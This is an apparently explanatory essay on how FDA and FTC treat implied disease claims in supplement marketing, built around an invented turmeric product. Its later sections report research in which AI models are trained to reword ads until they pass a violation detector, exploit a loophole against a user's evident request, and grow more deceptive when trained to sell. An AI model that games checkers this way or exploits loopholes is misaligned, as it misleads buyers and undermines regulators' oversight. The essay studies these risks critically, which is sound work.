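FDA's warning letter *Intelligent Remedies, Inc* (23 January 2026) involves a product much like the one in our example. The company sold a curcumin supplement called "Curecumin". The name seems to break FDA's condition against the word "cure", but FDA did not list it by itself as a claim. FDA's quotations for this product all came from a blog post on the company's website, "Why Curcumin/Tumeric is called 'CUREcumin' (5 reasons)".

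In the post, the company said curcumin had antiviral activity against HIV and herpes, benefits for depression similar to those of Prozac, and effects on the growth and spread of tumours. It presented these statements about an ingredient largely as research findings, but published them on the site where it took orders, under a title that linked the ingredient to its brand name. FDA concluded that Curecumin was an unapproved new drug. The company might have defended the same statements as general education if they had appeared in a textbook.

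FDA also charged that Curecumin and several of the company's other products were "misbranded". Once a product is a drug, its labelling must give directions that let an ordinary person use it safely for its intended purpose. FDA said nobody could write such directions for diseases that need a doctor's supervision. A blog post can therefore make a bottle's label illegal even if the label never mentions the disease.

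The company had last updated the post in December 2022, and FDA reviewed the website in August and September 2025. An owner who edits a product page may easily forget a post that old. FDA also quoted printed sheets that the company shipped with orders. In one, the company claimed that another product's ingredients "help to treat and even prevent arthritis". A customer would see that sheet only after paying, but it still counted as evidence of what the product was for.

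### How FDA reaches testimonials

The regulation does not mention testimonials, but FDA can use them against a seller in several ways. The simplest is to apply the criteria for wording. If the labelling quotes a customer as saying that her arthritis has gone, it claims an effect on a specific disease, and the ten criteria make no exception for customers' words. If she writes only that her swollen finger joints have stopped aching, FDA can ask whether those symptoms are characteristic of a disease.

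Some testimonials use images instead of words. A customer's photographs of her hands before and after taking the capsules would fall under "pictures", and a video could fall under "other means". FDA's tenth criterion covers anything that otherwise suggests an effect on a disease. FDA says this criterion lets it consider the context in which a claim appears on the label or in the labelling.

All of these routes apply to the label and labelling, but a company may publish customers' stories in places that are harder to classify, such as an old social media account. FDA can then rely on intended use, which is covered by 21 CFR 201.128. Citing that regulation in its 1998 proposal, FDA noted that a supplement with only structure/function claims in its labelling could still be a drug if FDA had other evidence that the seller intended it for a disease.

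In its 2026 warning letters to Meta Labs, Intelligent Remedies and Mineral BioSciences, FDA quoted each company's statements as evidence that the products were "intended for use as drugs", but did not say which of the ten criteria each statement met. The letters therefore leave unclear whether FDA sees a testimonial as "other means", as a case for the tenth criterion or simply as a disease claim in a customer's words, though the result for the seller is the same in all three cases.

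FDA's *Mineral BioSciences, LLC* (2026), a letter dated 5 June, shows how broadly the agency can interpret implied disease claims. FDA said it had reviewed the company's two websites and its Facebook and Instagram pages, and all the claims it quoted came from social media. Two were Instagram posts from February 2018 about customers. One customer had noticed "not only a drop in his blood pressure, but less pain in his joints", and the other had seen her glucose levels fall. Neither quotation names a disease or uses the word "treat".

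The other two quotations were Facebook posts about research on Ioniplex, an ingredient in both of the company's products. In one, the company wrote that "case reports" had shown that Ioniplex could help control blood sugar after meals. FDA noted that the social media pages directed people to the website where they could order, and concluded that the claims on those pages made both products drugs. Using an AI assistant to rewrite the entire online shop would not have changed those posts.

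FDA has for years treated customer testimonials as a company's own claims. Cohen Healthcare Law's *FDA takes aggressive stance on dietary supplement promotion and labeling* describes a warning letter to AMARC Enterprises in which FDA quoted testimonials from a "Customer Experiences" page as examples of such claims. One came from a customer who reported being free of lung cancer. FDA was deciding what the company was offering the products for, and the company had chosen to publish that story to sell them, so the testimonial was relevant even if the customer was sincere and the cancer had really gone.

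An unsolicited customer comment is weaker evidence because the company did not write or select it, but it becomes stronger if the company endorses it. Cohen Healthcare Law says FDA's letters at the time involved companies' responses to what consumers wrote online. By the same reasoning, if a customer writes under the turmeric seller's post that the capsules cured her arthritis, a reply of "So happy for you!" could count against the seller. Sharing the comment with the seller's followers would be worse, because the seller would be using it as advertising.

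In an advisory letter, FDA told Coco March to review its websites, labels, brochures, package inserts, videos, and the online shops and social media accounts it operated. It told the company to remove "product claims, consumer testimonials, metatags, and anything else that states or implies" that its products are useful against diseases. FDA used the same words in its letters to Pinnacle and BeyondLifestyle. This does not ban all testimonials. A customer can still write, for example, that the capsules are easy to swallow or arrived quickly.

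### Metatags, hashtags and search results

Metatags are text in a web page's code that describes the page to search engines and that visitors don't normally see. If the turmeric seller's code still contains "arthritis cure", someone who searches for a cure may be directed to a page that mentions only joint comfort, and arrive with arthritis already in mind. The tag is also good evidence of intended use, because it suggests which customers the seller was trying to reach.

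The regulation mentions neither metatags nor testimonials. FDA names metatags in the advisory letters as something to remove, but the letters to Coco March, Pinnacle and BeyondLifestyle do not quote any. The letters show that FDA considers metatags relevant, but not that a metatag alone has ever made a product a drug.

RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports a related case in which a company's website returned certain products when someone searched for a disease-related term. FDA said that associating the products with the term implied that they were intended for disease. RAPS tried the search function and found that it returned only exact matches for a word, so the company was unlikely to have deliberately tagged its products with keywords. If that is right, FDA treated search results that the company had not arranged as an implied disease claim. RAPS presented this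 broad reading only as a possible interpretation of FDA's letter.

Hashtags are easier to classify, although the advisory letters do not mention them. A hashtag is visible text, and "#arthritis" names a disease. In a social media post advertising the capsules, it implies that the product is for people with arthritis, so it falls under "anything else that states or implies" a disease use. The seller would have difficulty arguing that the hashtag only helps people find the post, because those people are looking for information on arthritis.

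### Why the disclaimer does not cure an implied claim

A seller could reasonably argue that the DSHEA disclaimer cancels any disease claim that the name and testimonials imply. FDA accepts that context can turn a doubtful phrase into a structure/function claim, as with "Soothing Sleep". The disclaimer is part of that context, and it states that the product is not intended to treat any disease.

But FDA treats the disclaimer as a separate requirement that doesn't make a disease claim lawful. FDA explains that the disclaimer has to deny any disease use because the law reserves disease claims of this kind for drugs. The disclaimer tells buyers about a limit the seller already has to respect. If it also made implied disease claims lawful, the ban on them would have almost no effect, since the law requires the disclaimer with every structure/function claim anyway. FDA's 2002 guide exempts authorised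 health claims but not disease claims that carry the disclaimer.

The disclaimer also gives buyers much less information than the context that makes "Soothing Sleep" acceptable. "For occasional sleeplessness" describes a use that does not involve a disease. The disclaimer states only what the product is not for, so buyers have to work out its purpose from the rest of the page. On the turmeric page, that would still include a name that suggests arthritis, a testimonial from a customer whose arthritis has gone and perhaps a trial in patients with osteoarthritis. The seller chose all of that material, but the law prescribes the disclaimer, so the disclaimer is weak evidence of what the seller is offering the capsules for.

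## Rewriting "cures arthritis": a worked example

So far the turmeric page has been only a sketch. Here it is in full, with an invented product, customer and trial:

- Name: "Arthrimeric" turmeric capsules
- Headline: "Cures arthritis"
- Picture: a knee with the joint glowing red
- Testimonial: "My arthritis has gone and I've given up my cane", from Joan, 71
- Study: "Turmeric extract for pain in knee osteoarthritis", in bold type beside the order button

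The page has no DSHEA disclaimer.

### Changing only the headline

The owner pastes the headline into an AI assistant and asks for a version that complies with FDA's rules. The assistant suggests "Supports joint comfort" and supplies the disclaimer. The owner puts both on the page and changes nothing else. A sentence-level rewrite like this one changes the wording of individual claims without examining the name, pictures, testimonials and citations around them.

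The new headline is an improvement because the seller no longer promises a cure there. The table shows what happened to the rest of the page.

| Element | What it conveys to a buyer | FDA criterion it meets | Did the rewrite change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline "Cures arthritis" | The capsules cure arthritis | First: effect on a specific disease | Yes, it is now "Supports joint comfort" |
| New headline | The capsules make joints feel better, and on this page that means arthritic joints | Arguably none alone; in this context the second, on symptoms | The rewrite added it |
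| Name "Arthrimeric" | The capsules are for arthritis | Fourth: product name | No |
| Red knee | The joint is painful or inflamed, and the capsules help | Probably the fourth: pictures | No |
| Joan's testimonial | The capsules cured a customer so well that she walks unaided | First: effect on a specific disease | No |
| Osteoarthritis study | Scientists have shown that the capsules relieve osteoarthritis | Fourth: citation of a publication | No |
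| Disclaimer | The seller does not intend the capsules for any disease | None; the law requires it with a structure/function claim | The rewrite added it |

The page still makes the disease claim. The owner has changed only one of the five original elements, and either the name or the testimonial alone would fail FDA's test. The picture is the weakest case, but few buyers would take the red as a neutral way to mark the joint when it appears next to a bold citation about osteoarthritis. The disclaimer doesn't help. One commentator quoted in SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FDA Warns Marketers of Supplements and Other Products* said a company can't claim that garlic prevents cancer and then deny right underneath that the product is meant to do so.

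FDA has objected to similar elements on real products. According to NutraIngredients, it faulted a Biomin Industries label because the product's name resembled "allergies". FDA told the seller of Fibrolief that its website testimonials were evidence of intended use. One came from a customer with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, who reported that their pain and fatigue had fallen "perhaps by 70%". In a warning letter to the seller of zuRelief, FDA (2022) quoted the company's statement that a 2009 study had found curcumin comparable to ibuprofen for knee osteoarthritis pain. FDA also quoted other claims by both sellers, so neither letter shows that a testimonial or a study was decisive by itself.

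Wording that sounded permitted did not protect the seller in FDA's *Ray's Vitamins* (2026), a warning letter of 24 April. The seller wrote that its product "supports ligament and tendon function" and provides nutrients for joint health, then added that people often use it for pain related to arthritis. FDA quoted the whole passage as evidence that the product was a drug. The arthritis sentence alone would probably have been enough. The case was also serious because the product contained two undeclared drugs.

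### How to spot the claim that remains

A reader can find an implied claim by covering the headline and asking what the product is for. On the edited page, the answer is still arthritis. Covering the other elements one at a time then shows which of them lead to that answer.

FTC staff apply similar reasoning to a hypothetical ointment called "Arthricure" in the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*. The advertisement promises older people that the ointment "maintains joint health and mobility". Two pictures show a woman leaning on a walker and then, after using the ointment, dancing with her husband. The staff conclude that, even without the name, the pictures and wording together likely convey that the ointment can dramatically improve arthritis symptoms. This is the staff's own reading, not a consumer survey result, but the advertisement is very similar to the turmeric page with its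 new headline.

Two sentences can also create a disease claim that neither makes alone. Nutraceuticals World's *FDA Releases Final Rule, Relaxes Scope Of Structure/Function Supplement Claims* (2000) reports that FDA would accept some claims to relieve minor pain, but not next to "helps promote healthy joints and flexibility", because the pair implies treatment of arthritis. The magazine objected that minor joint pain, like muscle pain, can come from too much exercise. That objection is reasonable for a page about sport, but on any other page, someone who checks sentences one by one would miss the implied disease claim.

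Sellers also reword single sentences without AI. The Tan Sheet's *Richardson Labs ArthredG osteoarthritis claims subject of FDA courtesy letter* describes a supplement called Arthred-G, whose maker claimed it gave "proactive nutritional support for cartilage degeneration". FDA objected that this suggested osteoarthritis. The company changed the claim to "nutritional support for cartilage regeneration", which removed the mention of damage. But cartilage only needs to regenerate if some of it has been lost, and the product's name still begins with "Arthr", so many readers would probably still think of a damaged joint.

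### Changing the message

A better rewrite starts with a review of the whole page to find the overall message it conveys to the buyer. On the turmeric page, the message is that the capsules treat arthritis. To replace it, the owner has to work out what the capsules do for people who don't have arthritis, and whether any evidence supports it.

The osteoarthritis trial can't settle that. Natural Products Insider, a trade publication, advises that evidence for a claim about flexibility or range of motion must not come from "a group of arthritis sufferers" and must show a benefit in a broader range of people. This is industry advice, not an FDA regulation.

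Suppose the owner has another hypothetical trial. Researchers gave 150 adults without joint disease either a placebo or the same turmeric extract at the dose in the capsules, while they all followed a walking programme. After 12 weeks, the turmeric group had kept slightly more flexibility in their knees. The trial gives the owner some support for a claim about flexibility, but none for the assistant's line about joint comfort, which the researchers did not measure.

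The revised page looks like this:

- Name: "Hillfield Turmeric"
- Headline: "Helps maintain knee flexibility in adults who walk regularly", with the disclaimer
- Picture: a healthy knee, with no red
- Testimonial: "Easy to swallow, and they arrived in two days"
- Study: the walking trial, in ordinary type in a reference list at the foot of the page, next to a smaller trial that found no benefit

With the headline covered, a visitor sees turmeric capsules that have something to do with knees. Someone with arthritis might still buy them hoping they will help, but the page no longer presents them as an arthritis treatment. The owner would also need someone qualified to judge whether one trial with a small effect is enough evidence.

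Trimming the old elements would not have worked. If the owner had cut Joan's testimonial to "I've given up my cane", it would no longer have named a disease, but people seldom use a cane unless they have trouble walking. The FTC and Maine's attorney general brought a complaint against Health Research Laboratories over advertising that told a similar story in pictures, showing a woman in a wheelchair and then, "24 hours after", knitting on the sofa. The company also mentioned joint pain, but a reader could infer from the pictures alone that she had recovered from something serious.

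The owner still has to check the site's metatags, old blog posts and social media accounts for the arthritis claim, and notify FDA of the new statement. An owner with no suitable trial should make no claim about joints, but the page could still state how much turmeric each capsule contains and how to take it.

### What the seller loses

The owner will probably sell fewer capsules with the revised page. People looking for help with arthritis are less likely to find it, and those who do will no longer read about Joan. The new claim is for people whose knees work normally, who have less reason to buy anything. The owner also has to pay for new labels and lose any recognition the name "Arthrimeric" had.

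Ivan Wasserman, a lawyer who advises supplement companies, told NutraIngredients that he sympathised with brands trying to stand out among many seemingly identical products. A name like "Hillfield Turmeric" doesn't help a brand do that. He advises companies with aggressive names to be extremely careful in the accompanying copy, so that the claims are clear. That could work for a name like "Soothing Sleep", but it is unlikely to make "Arthrimeric" acceptable, because buyers can recognise the disease in the name.

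Many of the lost sales would have depended on buyers believing a claim the seller had no approval to make. Other losses are harder to dismiss, because the osteoarthritis trial may be sound, and some people with arthritis would then miss information that could help them. A competitor that keeps its own picture of a glowing knee may also win those customers, at least until a regulator notices. The owner therefore has a financial reason to change only the headline.

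### What copy generators and substitution lists offer

Several companies now sell tools that automate the sentence-level rewrite. Their web pages are advertising, so they are useful evidence of which tools a supplement seller can buy, but not of what the law requires or how well the tools work.

On its Vietnamese-titled page *Công cụ tạo mô tả thực phẩm bổ sung bằng AI*, Descriptra promises that its AI description generator changes "cures disease" to "supports healthy function" and adds the disclaimer automatically. In *Supplement Ad Copy Generator*, MagicFit recommends words such as "supports" and "promotes", and warns against "treats", "cures", "prevents", "heals" and "fixes". MagicFit says its tool "enforces the allowed vocabulary automatically".

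Other vendors describe the law in similar terms. *Compliant Copy* (2026), a listing in the Shopify App Store, advertises an app for online shops. Its developer warns that "one wrong verb" can turn a product page into a drug claim, and offers to publish the rewritten copy, including a disclaimer, in one click. Alhena, which sells AI customer service agents, says in *AI Compliance for Supplement Brands* that the difference between structure/function and disease claims is "usually" a single word.

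FDA's warning letters don't support that view. *Supersmart USA, LLC* (2026) quotes only one claim for a product called Glucofit, "Helps to control blood glucose levels". FDA treated it as evidence that Glucofit was a drug, even though the claim names no disease and contains none of the five words on MagicFit's list.

A tool that focuses on verbs can also correct the wrong thing. Descriptra's example changes "Cures vitamin deficiency" to "Supports healthy vitamin D levels". But the ban on disease claims has an exception for classical deficiency diseases. A seller with evidence of such a benefit may have needed to name the disease and disclose how common it is, as the exception requires, rather than switch to "supports".

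Some vendors are more open about what their tools leave out. MagicFit tells users whose advertisements are still rejected to suspect the images or the landing page, which is the page the advertisement links to. It also calls substantiation "your homework". *ClaimGuard* (2026), another Shopify App Store listing, describes a tool that highlights doubtful phrases in titles, descriptions and some other product fields, but never edits or publishes anything. Its developer calls it advisory only. A person still has to make the decision and check the pictures and testimonials separately.

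People also write lists of substitute phrases. Oliver's *LABELING and MARKETING COMPLIANCE GUIDELINE* lists 12 risky phrases for supplement companies, each with a safer alternative. It replaces "Arthritis relief" with "Supports joint comfort and mobility", nearly the wording the assistant gave our owner. The law firm BCLP suggests "Promotes joint health" instead of "reduces the pain and stiffness associated with arthritis".

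Both lists include good advice about context. Oliver warns that a few "magic words" are not enough for compliance, because regulators consider the overall message. BCLP's first tip is to evaluate the entire label. But readers can easily use a list without following the advice, and its entries can be out of date. BCLP recommends "Helps maintain a healthy cholesterol level", although FDA dropped "healthy" from the cholesterol wording it accepted in 2000.

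### Why an assistant tends to stop at the headline

Language models learn by predicting text, much of it from the web, and their training data very probably includes many lists like Oliver's. So "supports joint comfort" is a likely answer when the owner asks for a legal version of "cures arthritis". A model may well have learned the warnings about context too. But the owner pasted in two words and asked for a replacement, and a short, familiar phrase seems to answer that request completely.

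The assistant also doesn't know about the product's name, Joan's cane or the glowing knee unless the owner mentions them. Many current assistants can read images and open web pages, so the owner could have shown it everything, but most people who want one sentence fixed probably don't think to do that.

This explanation is an inference. No study appears to have measured how often assistants rewrite a supplement claim without asking about the rest of the page, or whether they find the remaining disease claims when given the whole page. The consultancy article *Can AI/ChatGPT Help You Launch a Supplement Brand?* describes a different problem, that ChatGPT suggests unlawful claims such as "prevents cognitive decline", and recommends human review. But its example of a human edit replaces one sentence about memory with a milder one and adds the disclaimer. Human editors evidently also rewrite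 claims in isolation, and an assistant could have learned this from them.

Giving the software access to the shop would solve only part of the problem. *ContentGuard* (2026), also in the Shopify App Store, scores every page for risk, but its listing describes a tool that reads product descriptions and does not mention images or customer reviews. ComplyKit, which runs on the AI model Claude, reads every product title, description and tag in a shop, so it could detect the name "Arthrimeric". Its developer also promises to flag misleading testimonials in the product copy. But the one-click fix goes into the product description, and the developer does not list pictures among what the tool reads, so the red knee could stay on the page even if the owner accepted every suggestion.

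## What happens when copy is optimised to pass checks and to sell

A company can have a model write hundreds of headlines, score them and keep the best. It can also train the model on the scores. The resulting copy depends on whether the score measures success at passing a checker, appeal to buyers, or the accuracy of the message buyers take from it.

A company can easily measure whether its copy passes a checker and appeals to buyers. Software can check the copy in seconds, and the company can count sales or survey answers. Measuring accuracy is harder because the company has to find out what buyers think the copy promises and compare that with the evidence, so a company in a hurry will probably skip it.

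### How an implied claim survives the scoring

Suppose the turmeric seller keeps the rest of the "Arthrimeric" page and asks a model for new headlines. Software rejects any headline that names a disease or contains a word such as "cures". The seller then uses whichever remaining headline people with sore joints like best. The table compares the original headline with three invented ones.

| Headline | Passes the word check? | Likely appeal to someone with arthritis | What it conveys on this page |
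|---|---|---|---|
| "Cures arthritis" | No | High | The capsules cure arthritis |
| "Wake up to fingers that move freely" | Yes | High | The capsules relieve the morning stiffness of arthritis |
| "Supports joint comfort" | Yes | Medium | The capsules help arthritic joints |
| "500 mg of turmeric extract in every capsule" | Yes | Low | What is in the capsules, though the name and testimonial still point to arthritis |

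The seller will probably choose the headline about fingers. It contains no forbidden word, and a reader with arthritis will recognise her stiff hands in it. FDA could well call it a disease claim, because it promises relief from a characteristic symptom of arthritis. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the word check removes the explicit claim and choosing for appeal then favours the wording closest to it in meaning.

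This argument depends on the checker missing implied claims and on buyers preferring copy that promises relief. Researchers have studied both checkers and what appeals to buyers, but mostly for products other than supplements.

### Training a model to get past a checker

*R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tested on a live advertising platform. The system rewords rejected video advertisements so that they pass the platform's violation detector. It extracts the speech and on-screen text, replaces the offending sentences and rebuilds the video with a copy of the speaker's voice, leaving the pictures unchanged.

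During training, the model earned most of its reward by passing the detector, and no part of the reward depended on whether the marketing message was true. In the final stage, a pass was worth 5 points. A rewrite that passed could earn up to 0.4 more for changing few sentences and up to 0.5 for coherence. Another model judged coherence and gave full marks if the "core marketing message is fully preserved" and the edits only swapped forbidden terms for permitted synonyms.

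On about 1,000 test advertisements, 85.5% of the rewrites complied with the platform's rules, and 81.0% were both compliant and coherent. Without this training, 22.7% of the same underlying model's rewrites were both compliant and coherent. In a three-day live test, advertisers adopted the system's rewrites 21% more often than those from a version with simpler training.

The system did best on superlatives such as "No.1", where 98.9% of its rewrites complied, and worst on misleading exaggeration, at 76.2%. A likely reason is that a superlative depends on a particular word, which the system can replace. In a claim such as "look 20 years younger instantly", the message itself is the problem, so it is hard to comply without changing that message.

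Keeping the advertiser's message makes sense for many rejected advertisements. The owner of a good education app, for example, loses little by removing the phrase "No.1". None of the four policies that Chen and colleagues tested concerned disease claims. But if the turmeric seller used a system with the same rewards, the core message would be that the capsules treat arthritis, and the system would score best by implying this in a way that the detector missed.

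### Do models look for loopholes?

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin tested models that had no special training in getting round rules. In one scenario, they told a model to keep as many gold rings as it could while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" rings. In Grice's terms, "some" implicates more than one, but a model could hand over a single ring and claim to have complied.

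Llama-3.1-70B handed over only one object in 318 of 480 trials involving rings and other objects. When asked separately, it always correctly said that the user wanted more than one, so it wasn't simply misunderstanding the request. Several other models usually handed over more than one. In other scenarios, which involved an ambiguous tax law or game rule, Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the models more likely to choose the reading that suited their goal.

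The scenarios were artificial, the models are now old, and the researchers supplied the conflicting goal themselves. A supplement seller may create a similar conflict by asking an assistant to keep the sales message and obey FDA's rules. In the experiment the loophole harmed the user, whereas the seller would benefit from it at the buyer's expense. Choi and colleagues did not test whether models behave differently in that case.

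### Claim Advisor and the search for appealing claims

*Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Claim Advisor that searches for, writes and ranks product claims. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble funded the work and employs three of the four authors.

The tool uses data from best-worst choices, a kind of market research in which consumers see a few claims from a larger pool and pick their most and least favourite. After many such choices, researchers can rank the whole pool. Liang and colleagues turned results from past studies into 300 worked examples and put them in the model's prompt, along with a description of the target consumer. Some examples listed the claims ranked second to sixth, and others listed the five claims closest in meaning to the winner. Each example ended with the winner. The aim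 was for the model to work out what makes a claim win and write a better one.

The researchers then tested three rounds of 30 claims with consumers. Human experts wrote the first 30, of which 20% counted as highly appealing. Claim Advisor wrote the second 30 using the results of the first round, and the share rose to 33%. It wrote the third 30 using the results of the second round, and all 30 counted as highly appealing.

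The 100% pass rate is less impressive than it sounds. A claim's score was the share of its appearances in which consumers picked it as the best, and the researchers compared that score with a cut-off based on the company's earlier studies. If consumers chose only among that round's 30 claims, one claim could gain only when another lost. With five claims in each set, for example, the average score would be 20% however good the claims were. All 30 could pass only if the cut-off was below the average and no claim did much worse than the rest. So the result may partly mean that the claims had become alike, and Liang and colleagues did find that too much instruction in the prompt led to repetitive claims. They also didn't give the human experts the first-round results and ask them to try again, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

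As far as the paper shows, these were not disease claims about supplements. It does not name the products, but two of its authors work in beauty care and the one claim visible in a screenshot is "shiny skin". New claims still needed technical tests and legal review before the company could use them on a product.

A supplement company could copy the method and survey people with arthritis. The claims that came closest to promising relief would probably win, and the model would learn to write more like them. Legal review might stop some of these claims, but probably fewer if the lawyer saw only the headlines and not the finished page.

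Even without such data, models can write advertisements that people like. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared advertisements by language models and human experts. When both tailored advertisements to a reader's personality, the models' versions won 51.1% of the time and the experts' 48.9% (n = 400), a difference that was not significant. They report that the models did better in a second study, based on psychological principles of persuasion. They also note that each extra advertisement from a model costs almost nothing, so a seller can afford to test far more of them.

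### Does selling better mean misleading more?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to sell and then measured how often they misrepresented the product. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote one-paragraph sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics and were instructed to stay true to the descriptions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different biographies. Each customer read two pitches, gave an opinion and chose one.

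El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned from the pitches that most customers preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They then had the trained and untrained models compete on 1,024 new products, and asked GPT-4o to flag pitches that might involve unfair or deceptive practices.

| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model, above 50% | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative rise |
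|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

The relative rises look large because the starting rates were low. For Llama with text feedback, the 14% rise was from about 23 flagged pitches to about 27, out of 1,024. For Qwen, the 57% rise was from about 9 to about 15. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and Llama's results before and after training overlapped.

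The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. Qwen's win rate hardly changed, so the increase in its flagged pitches did not come with much higher sales.

An appendix has stronger evidence from a test in which the simulated customers had an age, income and education level instead of a biography. Llama trained with text feedback scored 7.1 points above an even split against the untrained model. The share of its pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and this time the three runs did not overlap. Under the same conditions, Qwen gained 7.8 points with no clear rise in flagged pitches. Training a model to sell can make it more misleading, though not in every case.

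One set of pitches was for a watch case. The pitch from the untrained Llama or Qwen model (the paper doesn't specify which) did not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description did not mention.

The researchers also asked people to choose between pitches written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The statistical test treated every choice as independent, although each person made up to 25, so the result is a little less certain than the published figure suggests. The result shows that the training also worked on real readers, but not whether the pitches misled them.

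For supplement copy, the study's main limit is what its GPT-4o check could find. A made-up material is fairly easy to spot by comparing the pitch with the product description, but an implied disease claim may contain no false words. El and Zou also did not ask what buyers would infer from each pitch, and larger or newer models might behave differently. The study is a reason to test what happens when companies train models on supplement sales, but its percentages do not measure how often the resulting copy would imply a disease.

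### Can automated checkers catch implied claims?

Optimising copy to pass a checker would be much less of a problem if the checker could reliably recognise implied disease claims. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on copy from Chinese online shops, including sellers' attempts to get round the rules by splitting words, using euphemisms or cropping pictures. Health supplements are the largest of its six categories, with 773 of the 2,833 texts and 4,167 of the 13,961 images.

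Each model received the rules for a category and had to name any that the copy broke. The best model on text, DeepSeek-R1, gave at least one correct answer for 54.6% of the samples, compared with 69.3% for human experts. On images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.8% and the experts 69.2%. Scores improved when the researchers merged overlapping rules and put all six categories into one prompt. The best model then scored 59.6% on text and 70.6% on images, but Xu and colleagues give no human score for that version.

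The researchers also examined 100 of GPT-4o's mistakes on images. In 79 of them, the model had picked out the relevant content but failed to find the rule that applied or misunderstood it. This suggests that a checker could miss implied disease claims. It may correctly describe a red knee and a customer who has given up her cane without concluding that the page implies the product treats arthritis.

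These scores probably understate how well a checker would do on ordinary copy today. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers removed samples on which all their filtering models agreed. The rules come from Chinese advertising law, and the sellers may have written the copy without AI.

More recent work suggests that a checker does better when it applies the rules step by step. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) tested systems on images from several fields, including advertisements judged against the UK's advertising code. A model that was only given the rules had an F1 score of 57.1 out of 100 on the advertisements. F1 combines the share of violations a system finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

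Kim and colleagues then used a stronger model to break each rule into yes-or-no questions, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The original model answered these questions using software that finds objects and reads text in an image. Its score rose to 74.9, but it still missed about 30% of the violations.

Yes-or-no questions would partly work for FDA's rule on citations, because software can check where a citation appears and how prominent it is. It is much harder to reduce what the labelling implies as a whole to such questions.

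A 30% miss rate also matters more when sellers can keep trying. If a seller submits five different implied claims to a checker that misses each one 30% of the time, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The true figure could be lower because rewrites of the same claim resemble each other. It could also be higher if the seller uses a model that learns from each rejection, as Tencent's system does in training.

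Some tests of health claims don't measure whether a model can recognise a bad claim. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice? (2025)* used the British and EU registers of health claims, but only the claims that regulators had authorised, so a model that called every claim supported would have got a perfect score. To measure whether a model can recognise bad claims, researchers would also have to include rejected claims and pages that imply a disease without naming one.

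### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A limited search of research papers found no study that measured how often AI-written supplement copy implies a disease treatment. The search did not cover regulators' screening tools. Measuring this in an experiment would not be especially difficult, but it would require human readers as well as software.

Researchers could start with 100 invented supplement pages, each with an explicit disease claim in the headline. On half of them, the name, picture, testimonial and citation would also point to the disease. On the other half, they would be neutral. Several current assistants would then rewrite the pages under different instructions:

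- make the headline comply with FDA's rules
- make the headline pass a particular checker
- make the headline pass the checker and appeal to buyers as much as possible
- review the whole page and remove any suggestion that the product treats a disease

Human copywriters would do the same tasks, so the researchers could tell whether AI makes any difference. Lawyers would judge each page under FDA's ten criteria without knowing who wrote it. Readers, some of them with the disease in question, would each see one page and say in their own words what the product is for. Some would see a page with only the ingredient and dose, to measure how many people already believe turmeric treats arthritis.

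The most useful result would be the share of pages that pass the checker but still lead readers to think the product treats a disease. To detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of readers who think this, the researchers would need roughly 350 readers per version by the usual statistical standards, and more if responses vary a lot between pages.

They should also repeat the rewriting over several rounds, as Liang and colleagues did. In one group, the model would learn from the headlines buyers liked best, and in the other, from headlines picked at random. If the disease message became more common only in the group that learned from buyers' choices, optimising for appeal would be the likely cause. If it stayed equally common in both, the rewriting would only be preserving a message already in the original copy.

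## What readers understand, and how the FTC judges it

The FTC does not need an experiment like that to bring a case. It can examine the whole advertisement and decide for itself what net impression a reasonable consumer would take from it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, an interpretation can be reasonable even if only a significant minority of consumers share it. When a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC considers how that group would understand it. The turmeric page is aimed at people with sore, stiff joints, who are probably quicker than most to think of arthritis.

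The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* of December 2022 advises supplement companies to start by identifying every claim an advertisement conveys, express or implied. If reasonable people could understand the advertisement in more than one way, the company needs evidence for each interpretation.

In one of the guidance's examples, an advertisement states that 90% of cardiologists take a certain vitamin. Even if that is true, readers will probably conclude that the vitamin is good for the heart, so the company has to prove the heart benefit as well as the statistic. In another example, an advertisement claims that a supplement boosts the immune system to help maintain a healthy nose and throat in winter, and shows pictures of people sneezing. FTC staff conclude that the advertisement probably conveys that the product prevents colds, and that the wording might convey this even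 without the pictures. An AI assistant could easily suggest such wording to a seller who asked for a legal version of "prevents colds".

Evidence for a health benefit generally has to come from randomised, controlled trials in people. FTC staff also say that including the DSHEA disclaimer does not stop an otherwise deceptive advertisement from being deceptive.

Courts have largely accepted this approach. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that a company had deceptively advertised its pomegranate juice and supplements. The FTC had found that many of the advertisements implied benefits against heart disease, prostate cancer or erectile dysfunction. The court let the FTC rely on its own reading of an advertisement, without a consumer survey, where the implied claim was reasonably clear.

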